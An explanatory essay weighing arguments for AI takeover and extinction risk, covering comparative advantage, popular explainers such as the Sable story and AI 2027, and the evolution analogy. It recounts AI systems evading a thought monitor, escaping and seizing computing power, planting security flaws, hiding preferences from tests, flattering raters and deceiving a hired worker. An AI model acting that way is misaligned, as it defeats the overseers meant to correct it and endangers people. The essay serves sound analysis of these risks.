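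The examples support the claim that a slight preference would probably not give people a good future. They are weaker evidence against the claim that some people would survive, since people remain alive in several of them, though often miserable or under the AI's control. Yudkowsky and Soares think even that outcome is unlikely, because they expect AI preferences to be much stranger than those in the examples.

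*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* defends the book's title by arguing that if a friend is about to drink poison, you shout "You'll die!" even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life and leave them paralysed. The comparison justifies leaving out remote possibilities. It fits poorly for someone who agrees with Greenblatt that extinction after a takeover is about 25 per cent likely, since survival is then not a remote possibility, but they would still have every reason to shout a warning.

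### Could people earn their keep?

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another of the book's online answers, argues that even if an AI that didn't care about people found them useful, it could almost always meet its goals more efficiently another way. People are fairly symmetrical, for example, but an AI that loved symmetry could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. Even if the AI needed human bodies, it would have no reason to keep the present population free and happy, since it could use people the way egg farmers use hens that they don't let roam.

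A common reply draws on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 reports or inspect 100 bridges, while a person can write one report or inspect one bridge. The machine could write ten reports in the time it takes to inspect one bridge, while the person could write only one. If the machine gives the person five reports for each inspection, the person gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine ends up with five more reports than if it had inspected the bridge itself.

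The same figures also limit wages. The machine can inspect a bridge in a hundredth of an hour, so its owner will never pay a person more per hour than the value of a hundredth of an hour of machine time. If machine time costs $1 an hour, a person can earn at most one cent an hour, or $20 for a working year of 2,000 hours. That is far less than the $470 that a year's grain could cost if solar panels competed for farmland, so the person would starve despite always having work.

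Defenders of the optimistic view accept this. *AGI will not make labor worthless* agrees with a reader that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat. Its optimistic case rests on history and on people who own AIs spending their gains on things other people make. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the theory identifies who should do which task to maximise output, and that the resulting wage can be too low to live on. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also acknowledges that both sides can gain from a trade even if one of them gets almost all the benefit.

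Wages would be higher if machine time were scarce. Econlib gives the example of a radiologist who keeps the work that requires judgement, because the computing power needed for that work could instead read thousands of scans. In the bridge example, machine time at $1,000 an hour would raise the wage ceiling to $10 an hour, which is enough to live on. But *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* notes that machine time might be expensive because energy was scarce, in which case people and AIs might compete for the same energy. Food would then become more expensive too, so higher pay might not help.

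All of this assumes that the AI has to pay people for their land and work. In Ricardo's theory, countries trade only if trade leaves them better off than they would be on their own, but *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out that someone facing a conqueror may not have the option of being left alone. An AI that could take people's land or force them to work would not need to trade with them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that the theory gives an AI a reason to trade with people who are already protected from seizure, but does not protect anyone else.

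Some writers therefore want to build that protection into the law before any AI is dominant. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that, under current law, people and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though both would be badly harmed by the conflict. They propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that peaceful trade becomes the better strategy.

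Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories (Filan 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*), expects property rights to protect people even from much more powerful AIs. Similarly, the other American states don't seize Alaska's trillion dollars of wealth, though together they could change the law to allow it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that if a coalition of AIs robbed humanity, each member would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next, and there would be less to buy because others would stop working and investing.

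That gives many AIs of similar strength a reason for restraint, but a single dominant AI has no reason to fear being next. Even a coalition might find a way to protect only its own members. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same online resources as the poison comparison, suggests that AIs might work hard to prove to one another that they can be trusted, because guaranteed agreements would be so valuable. People could not offer the same guarantee, and many past legal systems protected some people's property while allowing others to be robbed.

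### Would nature survive?

Forests could grow back over ruined cities after a nuclear war, but after an AI takeover the AI would still be there, using the same sunlight, land and minerals that plants and animals need. An indifferent AI would therefore have no more reason to spare nature than to spare people.

A misaligned AI might value nature slightly. Conservation is a common theme in human writing, and an AI may learn it more easily than everything that makes a human life go well. If an AI could take control only by killing people, it might still leave forests alone, because forests, unlike people, can't build a rival AI.

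People could also survive without nature. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, keeping people in a shelter would take even less, and storing them as digital copies might take only a trillionth. An AI with a very weak preference for human survival might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in a sealed building. An AI that valued nature might still change it. It might remove parasites and predators, as some people would if they could, and the AI's preferences would determine which wildlife remained.

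## How is the argument explained to non-specialists?

Most people meet the argument in newspapers, videos or popular books rather than in technical work, and these have room for only part of it. Critics also have trouble finding the whole argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer, though it does have a central figure in Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of Yudkowsky's thinking about AI is scattered through a collection of online essays that *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* puts at 1.2 to 1.4 million words.

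### A sentence, a story and a list

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field.

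The statement contains no mechanism, date or probability, which partly explains why so many people could sign it. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and people who put it at 95 per cent can both want to reduce it. Readers learn that well-informed people are worried, but not why. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence. These replies mostly concern priorities because the statement gives no reasoning to test.

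Bostrom's paperclip machine supplies the missing mechanism. In under a minute, a listener can see how a harmless goal could lead to mass death without any hatred, which covers the second, third and fifth links of the chain. Bostrom assumes the first and fourth links, that the machine is a superintelligence and that nobody manages to stop it. A thought experiment may fairly do this, since its purpose is to isolate one relationship. But a listener who forgets these assumptions is left with a prediction about paperclips, which is easy to ridicule.

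A numbered argument turns the stipulations into premises. One version, posted online in February 2026 as an attempt at the simplest possible case, has four steps:

1. The biggest technology companies are building AI that will outdo people at nearly all work of economic or military value.
2. Much of this AI will pursue goals in the real world.
3. Developers grow and shape an AI instead of programming it, so they can neither specify its goals nor check them.
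4. The result could be very bad.

A reader who disagrees can now say which step is wrong. However, the last step has to cover resources, resistance to shutdown and death all at once. The supporting text also moves from "could" to a claim that, by default, people who share the world with far more capable beings won't get what they want. That may mean they are dead, or comfortable but powerless. The argument is strongest for the broad conclusion that people won't get what they want, but a reader can easily come away with the narrower one that they will die.

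### Essays, questions and answers

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, one of his plain-language essays on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists his assumptions. He assumes that AI capable of automating scientific research will arrive in a world much like today's. He also assumes that developers will build it by trial and error without understanding how it works inside, keep pushing it to be more ambitious, and take no specific measures against the problems he describes. On those assumptions, he thinks disaster is likely.

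Karnofsky prefers the word "aim" to "want". The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in the sense that it chose moves that fitted a plan for getting there, which required no desires. He imagines an AI assistant asked to buy a great television at a great price. It can write emails and run code, so its plan might include deceiving a seller or exploiting a security flaw. Karnofsky expects companies to notice such crude behaviour and train it away. He worries that they will remove only the behaviour they detect, which would reward systems for hiding the rest.

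A simple example illustrates his explanation of how training could reward deception. Suppose a person rates an AI's answers to 100 questions and is mistaken about five of them. An AI that always tells the truth gets 95 good ratings, while one that tells the person whatever they already believe gets 100. Training would therefore favour the second AI, even though nobody intended it to flatter people.

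When people repeat the conclusion, the assumption they are most likely to leave out is that nobody takes countermeasures. "Disaster is likely if nobody does anything to prevent it" is a much weaker claim than "disaster is likely", and developers already take some countermeasures. Karnofsky himself reports that estimates of the risk range from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

The essay ends with answers to eight common questions, such as whether the danger depends on AI being conscious and whether many AIs with different goals would keep one another in check. Whole websites use this format, including the online answers that accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It suits readers who arrive with one objection, but it gives every question a similar amount of space, regardless of how much the argument depends on the answer. The takeover argument would hardly change if AI turned out to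 be conscious, but it would be much weaker if AIs reliably restrained one another.

### The news explainer

Axios published its explainer on 9 September 2026, the day after AI researchers publicly discussed the chance of extinction within a decade. It distinguishes people using AI as a weapon from people losing control of it, but then blurs the two by describing a rogue AI that develops weapons "for nefarious actors", which would be misuse rather than loss of control if the AI were acting at their request. The explainer describes at some length what a rogue AI might do, which covers the fourth and fifth links of the chain, but it mentions misaligned goals as the reason only in passing, so readers learn very little about the second and third links.

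Non-specialists also get a list of estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 per cent. Elon Musk has put it at around 20 per cent, Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10 to 25 per cent for a "catastrophic outcome". Axios warns that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, but it doesn't specify which of these most of the people on its list meant, or over what period, so the figures can't be compared.

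Hinton's answers show how much the wording could matter. MIRI quotes him giving a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere putting "the existential threat" at more than 50 per cent, without giving a date. He has also called all such estimates wild guesses.

### Scenarios on screen and on paper

Animated videos can reach people who wouldn't read an essay. One follows a fictional model called Omega, which learns a helpful persona in training but sometimes slips into a harmful one. Omega's developer is racing against rivals and uses many copies of the model to work on the company's software. Some of the harmful copies write subtle security flaws into the code, use them to take over the company's computers, corrupt the training of the next model and copy themselves to servers abroad. They then secretly take control of AIs that already run banks, supply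 chains and government offices.

The script supports many of these steps with real events. For example, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and GPT-4 told a hired worker during a safety test that it was a person with poor eyesight. These events are reasonable evidence for the individual steps but much weaker evidence that the steps would follow one another. The narrator also tells viewers that many things would have to go wrong. But while the script argues that AI could disempower humanity, it moves from hidden control of the economy to the end of humanity in a single phrase, without explaining why extinction would follow.

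The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Critch and Tsimerman describe it as a detailed prediction that reaches a decision point near the end of 2027, after which humanity may or may not die out. The branching reminds readers that the outcome depends on what people decide. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, praises its plot for being boring. An AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing, its developer releases it for the usual commercial reasons, and people give it control of the economy because that makes them money. A dull plot gives sceptics fewer surprises to object to. But if the world looks ordinary in 2028, readers may reject the reasoning along with the timetable.

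### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became a bestseller at once, and a member of Congress later held it up in the chamber, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). The book's title makes a conditional prediction without a "probably". Astral Codex Ten guesses that people at MIRI put the chance of extinction at around 95 to 99 per cent, so the title only slightly overstates Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. The book's first part makes the general case, the second tells a story, and the third proposes an international ban on further AI progress.

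The general case relies heavily on parables. In one, gods are competing through the species they sponsor, and two million years ago the god of the apes announces that the game is nearly won. The scorpion-god objects that apes have no claws or poison, and the redwood-god, hearing that they will walk on the Moon, asks which part of an ape will produce the rocket fuel. Readers know the ape-god was right, so they laugh at objections like those they might otherwise have raised about a machine without hands. The parable works well against the idea that intelligence can't make up for a weak body. It can't show how often such boasts come true, because it uses an example in which the boast did.

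A second set of stories is about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged that later becomes superintelligent. In the simplest version, Mink cages people and makes them chat with delight all day. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a toy example and then add complications. A small complication leads Mink to prefer artificial chat partners and kill the human ones. In a version with a larger one, meaningless strings of text set off Mink's sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, so it arranges to receive those forever. A still larger one leads Mink to prefer angry partners, for no reason anyone could have foreseen.

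Each version makes the AI's eventual preference harder to guess from its training. Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to learn that such preferences are hard to predict, and they support this mainly by comparing AI training with human evolution. The stories show that many different preferences could grow out of one training target, but not that most of those preferences would be fatal. In the toy version, people survive, although miserably.

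The middle of the book tells a story, summarised in detail by Astral Codex Ten, about an AI called Sable. A company called DeepAI finds a way to make Sable much cleverer by running it on more chips at once, and tests this on hard mathematical problems. DeepAI has forbidden Sable to think about improving itself and has set a smaller AI to watch for such thoughts. Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognise, and while thinking this way it decides to escape. It arranges its answers so that the weaker version DeepAI sells to the public picks up the desire to escape, along with instructions.

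Copies of that version find one another, steal Sable's full program and run it on rented computers, which they pay for with stolen cryptocurrency. They recruit people who believe that Sable is their boyfriend. Sable doesn't kill everyone yet, because it still needs people to keep the power on. It releases an infection that feels like a mild cold but gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, humanity gives Sable enormous computing power and puts barely monitored AI to work throughout the economy. Sable eventually has enough computing power to work out how to become superintelligent without losing its own goals, and it does so. It then has robots or newly invented tiny machines to do the work, so it no longer needs people. They die either because Sable kills them or because its industry makes the planet too hot.

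In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI acquires, one at a time, the things that RAND's researchers thought it would need, including the ability to run without human maintainers. They present the story as only one example of how disaster might happen, since nobody can know how it really would.

Reviewers have judged the story as a forecast anyway. Scott Alexander complains on Astral Codex Ten that every twist gives readers another chance to say "I dunno, sounds kind of crazy". He finds the new method for using more chips especially convenient, because it makes a single AI dangerous before anyone has time to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a sudden jump, but many other researchers worried about AI don't. Alexander suspects that the two are also still answering critics from around 2005, who thought nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet. People have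 since connected AI to nearly everything, so the story doesn't need an elaborate escape.

In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds only two sentences in the book's introduction about why AI should leap so quickly from below human ability to far above it. The Sable chapters rely on such a leap, and so does the book's claim that humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap. That is plausible for the claim that an AI could eventually overpower people, but much less so for the claim that nothing learned beforehand would help.

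Some of the plot now looks less outlandish. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face incident organised themselves much as the copies of Sable do, but they coordinated badly and people stopped them. The incident is therefore better evidence for the scenes in which copies find one another than for the long, patient plan.

Reviewers disagree about how well the book teaches. The semi-outsider wanted one simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's case and mostly found it there. Collier advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, because they contain the real argument. Reviewers agree more about the policy chapters. Transformer's *Book Review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares present their proposals in the most shocking way possible, by talking about bombing data centres, even though all international agreements rest implicitly on military force. Astral Codex Ten makes nearly the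 same complaint and favours describing the plan as ordinary arms control.

### "But how?"

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios, including the one in which machines crowd out farming, because people who hear that AI could kill everyone keep asking how it would happen. They also wanted to create common knowledge, since officials may each find extinction plausible but keep quiet because raising it feels fantastical. A published story gives them something to point to. Large institutions also need some public support before they act, and that support is hard to win when people can't picture the danger.

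The drawback is that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, just as doubts about the links of the chain compound. A plot with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the previous ones, has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening, and a critic can attack it at ten points. Yet detail can make a story feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though any flood that fit the second description would also fit the first. A vivid scenario can therefore persuade a casual audience too easily, even if it doesn't persuade a critical one at all.

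Yudkowsky has often argued in the abstract instead, with a comparison to chess. Someone who watches an amateur sit down against Stockfish can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but they can predict that it will win. Chess ratings make this precise. If one player's rating is D points above another's, their expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

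A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91 per game, and one rated 800 points above has an expected score of 0.99, whatever opening they play. On this view, showing that Sable's cancer plot would fail helps humanity no more than blocking one line of attack helps an amateur against a much stronger player.

The chess comparison is sound as far as it goes, but that formula describes games between players who start with equal pieces and follow the same rules. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Skill is also not enough to win without adequate means, since even Stockfish can't checkmate anyone if its only piece is a king. Someone who asks "But how?" may therefore want to know exactly what the AI would do, which nobody can reasonably be expected to say, or what means it would have, which deserves an answer. Karnofsky's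 count of AI copies and RAND's search for a lethal method were both attempts to answer the second question.

Telling several stories also helps, and Critch and Tsimerman tell one for each of their five categories. The routes to disaster aren't independent, though, which limits how much each extra story adds to the total probability. If 20 routes were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 64 per cent. But if all of them needed an AI with a badly wrong objective, and the chance of that were 20 per cent, the total could never exceed 20 per cent. A critic therefore achieves much more by refuting a premise that every story shares than by showing that one weapon wouldn't work. In Sable's case, another weapon could replace the infection, but the sudden leap in ability is harder to replace, which is why the better critics concentrate on it.

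### A newcomer works through the objections

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, had avoided the subject of AI risk for years. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he feared what he might have to do if he came to believe the danger was real. He wondered how he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he accepted a 30 per cent risk within five years and did little about it. He had once declined to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that it turned readers into vegetarians.

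Immediately after receiving his own Fields Medal in 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He later asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute, and Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation justifies the work without requiring anyone to settle on a p(doom), but it assumes that mathematicians can reduce the risk at all.

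Gowers describes the debate as layers, with people's first objections at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and replies to those replies above that. He admits that until recently his own arguments came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, and he thinks it was never released probably because he had offered little beyond such arguments. He asks that people who dismiss the risk know the replies to their objections and have answers to them, but he doesn't try to persuade readers of any particular estimate of the risk.

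His main objection in that conversation was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The usual reply is Karnofsky's example of Deep Blue, which found its way to checkmate without wanting anything. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) fully accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, and recognises that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim AI literally has desires. It still questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

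One answer is that such reasoning is justified when it predicts what a system will do. It predicts Stockfish's play very well, and it made sense of the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. But both examples concern a single task. Deep Blue's aim ended with the game, so it isn't evidence of whether training would give an AI aims that carry over between tasks and have no upper limit.

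## Does the comparison with evolution hold?

Chess computers can't show whether training would give an AI lasting aims, so Yudkowsky and Soares turn to natural selection, the only process known to have produced minds as capable as ours. Over millions of years, genes that helped their carriers leave descendants became more common. This process favours what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the genes that relatives pass on as well as a person's own children. Yet hardly anybody wants that; people want sweet food, sex and status, which used to go along with having surviving children. With modern technology, they now sweeten their drinks with sucralose and use contraception.

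Yudkowsky and Soares compare evolution with gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of a network's parameters would affect its score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve the score. In this comparison, the training score corresponds to genetic fitness, and the options open to a superintelligence correspond to modern technology. In the book's story about the chatbot Mink, meaningless strings of text correspond to sucralose.

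*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online resource for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains the mechanism with squirrels. A squirrel that buried nuts because it wanted descendants would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. An urge to bury nuts needs a much simpler brain, and squirrels had to survive the winter long before they could have understood it. Similarly, sweetness used to indicate nutritious food, and nutritious food helped people have children, so a liking for sugar was a proxy for a proxy. Yudkowsky and Soares see a present-day parallel in chatbots. They argue that because flattery earned good ratings in training, chatbots flatter users even when this feeds a delusion.

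### What the analogy is meant to prove

People use the analogy to support three different conclusions:

- An AI's goals will differ from its training target.
- The difference will be large enough to be disastrous.
- The difference will appear suddenly as the AI becomes more capable.

One clear case is enough to show that the first of these can happen. In *The Standard Analogy*, an online dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist keeps returning to evolution because it is "our only example" of an optimising process that produced a general intelligence. That is a good reason to study evolution, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often training goes wrong or how badly.

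The book's argument that different goals lead to disaster also assumes that some unwanted preferences will appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built other AIs, and that developers won't find and fix them all in time. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if every problem appeared early and had an easy solution, their warning would be that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies". Reviewers have complained that the book relies on the comparison with evolution without addressing how AI training differs from evolution. *Resources for Chapter 4*, from the same website, replies that the chapter covers those differences implicitly, which partly concedes the complaint.

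### Did natural selection train anyone?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals for people to depart from, but accepts that rewording the comparison answers it. Natural selection can be treated as a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and humans still don't care about reducing that loss.

Other critics regard the human case as a success, since there are now about eight billion of us. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares answers that scoring high on genetic fitness is different from caring about it. He asks whether readers would give up their enjoyment of everything they see in exchange for more descendants, as a creature devoted to genetic fitness would. Most people would refuse, for reasons unrelated to fitness. Soares is right about motives, but the critics have a point about results, because people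 have so far spread their genes very successfully without making that their goal, although birth rates have fallen below replacement level in much of the world.

### Values, or a way of learning them?

Quintin Pope makes a more fundamental objection. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), also published as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that natural selection did not train human values directly. Genes build a brain that can learn, along with circuits that make some experiences rewarding, and the person's values then develop from experience. Pope is a leading researcher in shard theory, which compares AI training with how a person learns within a lifetime, and he discussed the theory on the podcast AXRP (2023).

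Pope argues that natural selection did roughly what researchers do when they choose a network's design, and that learning in childhood does roughly what gradient descent does. On this view, a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are like two training runs of the same design on different data. The analogy with evolution requires a mind that has finished learning and then misbehaves in a new environment, but each generation starts learning afresh. Pope concludes that people's indifference to genetic fitness is no evidence that AI will be misaligned with human values.

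That goes too far, because new options also reach people who have already grown up. A woman of 35 who has never heard of contraception may start using it within weeks of a clinic opening in her village, and adults who taste ice cream for the first time usually like it. These people behave differently in a new environment from the one in which their minds developed. However, they mostly keep their affections and loyalties, including their attachment to their children. Learning within a lifetime therefore supports the first conclusion much more strongly than the second.

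The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), agrees with Pope that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He says another school of thought, which includes Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to it. Part of the dispute is therefore about human psychology, because the more of our wants are inborn, the more natural selection resembles a process that trains a mind directly.

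Byrnes also argues, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, that people will mostly design the learning algorithm themselves and be able to read it. This is true of gradient descent, which a textbook can explain in a few pages, but not of the network it produces, which is where any unwanted goal would be.

### Feedback, inspection and correction

William MacAskill criticised the analogy in his *Mini-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which 80,000 Hours lists among the critiques of the book. He argued that developers are trying to build AI that behaves well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas natural selection was not trying to produce creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in them. Developers can test a system in many situations, including ones chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and can shape its behaviour in detail throughout training. They can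 also use interpretability tools, which partly reveal what a network is computing.

MacAskill adds that developers can train against a desire for power, whereas evolution rewarded it. Boudry and Friederich likewise describe natural selection in *The Selfish Machine* as ruthlessly competitive, with altruism and cooperation evolving only under specific conditions. (Their paper mostly concerns a separate argument, that AIs might become selfish if they themselves evolved.)

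Pope and Nora Belrose put more weight on the training method. Their essay *AI is easy to control* calls gradient descent "white-box" optimisation because it uses the network's internal workings to calculate each change, whereas a parent or an animal breeder can respond only to behaviour. Pope had argued similarly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution could influence minds only indirectly, through genes, while researchers train the whole system. *AI is easy to control* estimates the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, which Byrnes considers much too low in his reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Commenting on that reply, Belrose maintains that the essay's argument covers almost any AI that developers align by white-box methods, whether or not it resembles a language model.

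Soares replied to the essay in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, after only skimming it. He points out that developers can have every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares predicting a model's behaviour from these numbers to predicting a person's behaviour from their DNA, and reports that engineers know even less about how the numbers determine behaviour. Soares expects better understanding to arrive eventually, but thinks companies will use it to build more capable systems before they know enough to align them. He also gives little weight to AI's good behaviour so far, arguing that nobody would expect squirrels to invent birth control, so the fact that they haven't is hardly evidence about what much cleverer squirrels would do.

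Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the essay. He said white-box optimisation gives developers more control even if they have no idea how the network works, because gradient descent does the calculation for them. Soares had also objected that an AI could know what people want without caring about it, and Pope answered that the essay was about caring too. He and Belrose think a network can easily learn human values and connect them to its decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation.

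Evolution is a particularly poor guide to that claim. As Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains, biologists worked out the full range of causes of reproductive success only within the last century. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not desire it. But a language model has read millions of discussions of honesty and human welfare before anyone trains it as an assistant. It therefore already has the concepts its developers want it to care about, but it also has similar ones, such as winning approval, and flattering chatbots suggest that training can make a model care about one of those instead.

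How much the developers' advantages help depends on which unwanted preferences their tests can expose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training leaves an AI with 20 unwanted preferences and that testing has a 90 per cent chance of exposing each one. If developers can remove whatever they find, two will remain on average. But suppose that five of the 20 influence the AI only when it has a real chance to seize power, which no test can safely offer. Then testing exposes none of those five, and an average of 6.5 remain. Soares expects a capable AI to distinguish a staged opportunity from a real one, and he notes that even Newton's mechanics failed at very high energies after passing a great many tests.

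Critics can answer that a preference would have no reason to develop if it never influenced behaviour in training. This is a good reply to the idea of a ready-made secret plan, but a weaker one to the sweetener problem, in which an ordinary preference has an unwelcome effect once new options appear. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, MacAskill still puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 1 to 10 per cent and favours many kinds of precaution, including ways to slow development.

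### Dogs and children as alternatives

Paul Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training and prefers animal breeding, in which people decide what to reward. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones then ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until their descendants were far more capable than humans are now.

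Dogs are an encouraging example. Over roughly ten thousand years, people turned wolves into animals with lower levels of stress hormones, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Dogs care no more about genetic fitness in the abstract than we do, but they largely have the temperament breeders wanted. Gradient descent can also adjust the whole network after every batch of examples, whereas a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation.

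But no breeder has given a dog the power to reshape the world. A superintelligent dog that adored its owner might prefer an owner who never left the house, and it would be able to bring that about. Breeding is the better analogy for how developers choose what to reward, but natural selection better illustrates what happens when a mind suddenly has far more options than its ancestors had. Christiano's scenario avoids part of this problem by letting abilities grow gradually under supervision, so it depends on developers going slowly enough to check each step.

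Learning within a lifetime also resembles AI training in that experience adjusts the brain in fine detail. But parents have less control than developers. The brain's basic rewards are largely fixed, and some people enjoy bullying or cheating however well their parents raise them. Developers can choose not to reward such behaviour, provided they recognise it. Pope considers this comparison more informative than the one with evolution, but says that is a very low bar.

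### How far from the target?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent is very different from natural selection, but they think the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* starts from the size of the human genome, which has three billion DNA bases of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Those genes have to guide the construction of an entire brain. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that genes for real friendship were a simpler way to achieve this than a complete guide to when betrayal would benefit them.

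Gradient descent can adjust billions or trillions of parameters, so it has room for the guide. A language model can also learn to write kindly without being kind, just as a person can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. *Human Values Are Contingent* adds that friendship and romantic love grew out of particular features of our ancestors' lives, such as their need for allies. Other animals evolved differently. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals.

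This is a good answer to anyone who expects kindness to come automatically with intelligence. It is less useful for showing that an AI's goals would be disastrous, since the more AI training differs from evolution, the less the human example reveals about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that any process that selects minds by their behaviour will have a complicated connection to what those minds want, though the complications vary. That is consistent, but it doesn't indicate how far an AI's goals would be from what its developers want. The extra capacity that could store a guide to lying could also store a much more accurate version of what developers want.

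### Would the difference appear suddenly?

Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. They point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope attributes that leap to culture. He argues that in most species only genes pass information to the next generation, so what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to teach their children much of what they had learned.

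If a brain makes two small adjustments per second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes more than 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection takes to make one. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. They already devote most of their computing to training large models, rather than to training millions of small ones and deleting what each has learned. They do train each new model largely from scratch, but if every model takes ten times as much computing as the last, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so recovering all of that work would be a modest gain. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly by doing AI research or gathering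 its own training data. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance, and he thinks most alignment methods would keep working through them.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one event in human history doesn't make the whole of evolution irrelevant. He argues that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. One reader of Pope's essay thought that humans had made at least two such leaps, the second once enough behaviourally modern people were living together, and that this pattern might reflect something general about intelligence. Other animals also pass on some learned skills, as chimpanzees do with tools, so culture alone doesn't explain why only human knowledge kept accumulating. These replies allow for a sudden jump in AI, but they don't identify a mechanism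 that would produce one.

### Testing the analogy point by point

| Point of comparison | Human evolution | AI training | Which conclusion survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by results | Favours whatever leaves descendants | Strengthens whatever scores well | Goals can differ from the target |
| New options | Technology arrives after minds have evolved | An AI may gain real power after training | Goals can differ, and the difference may stay hidden at first |
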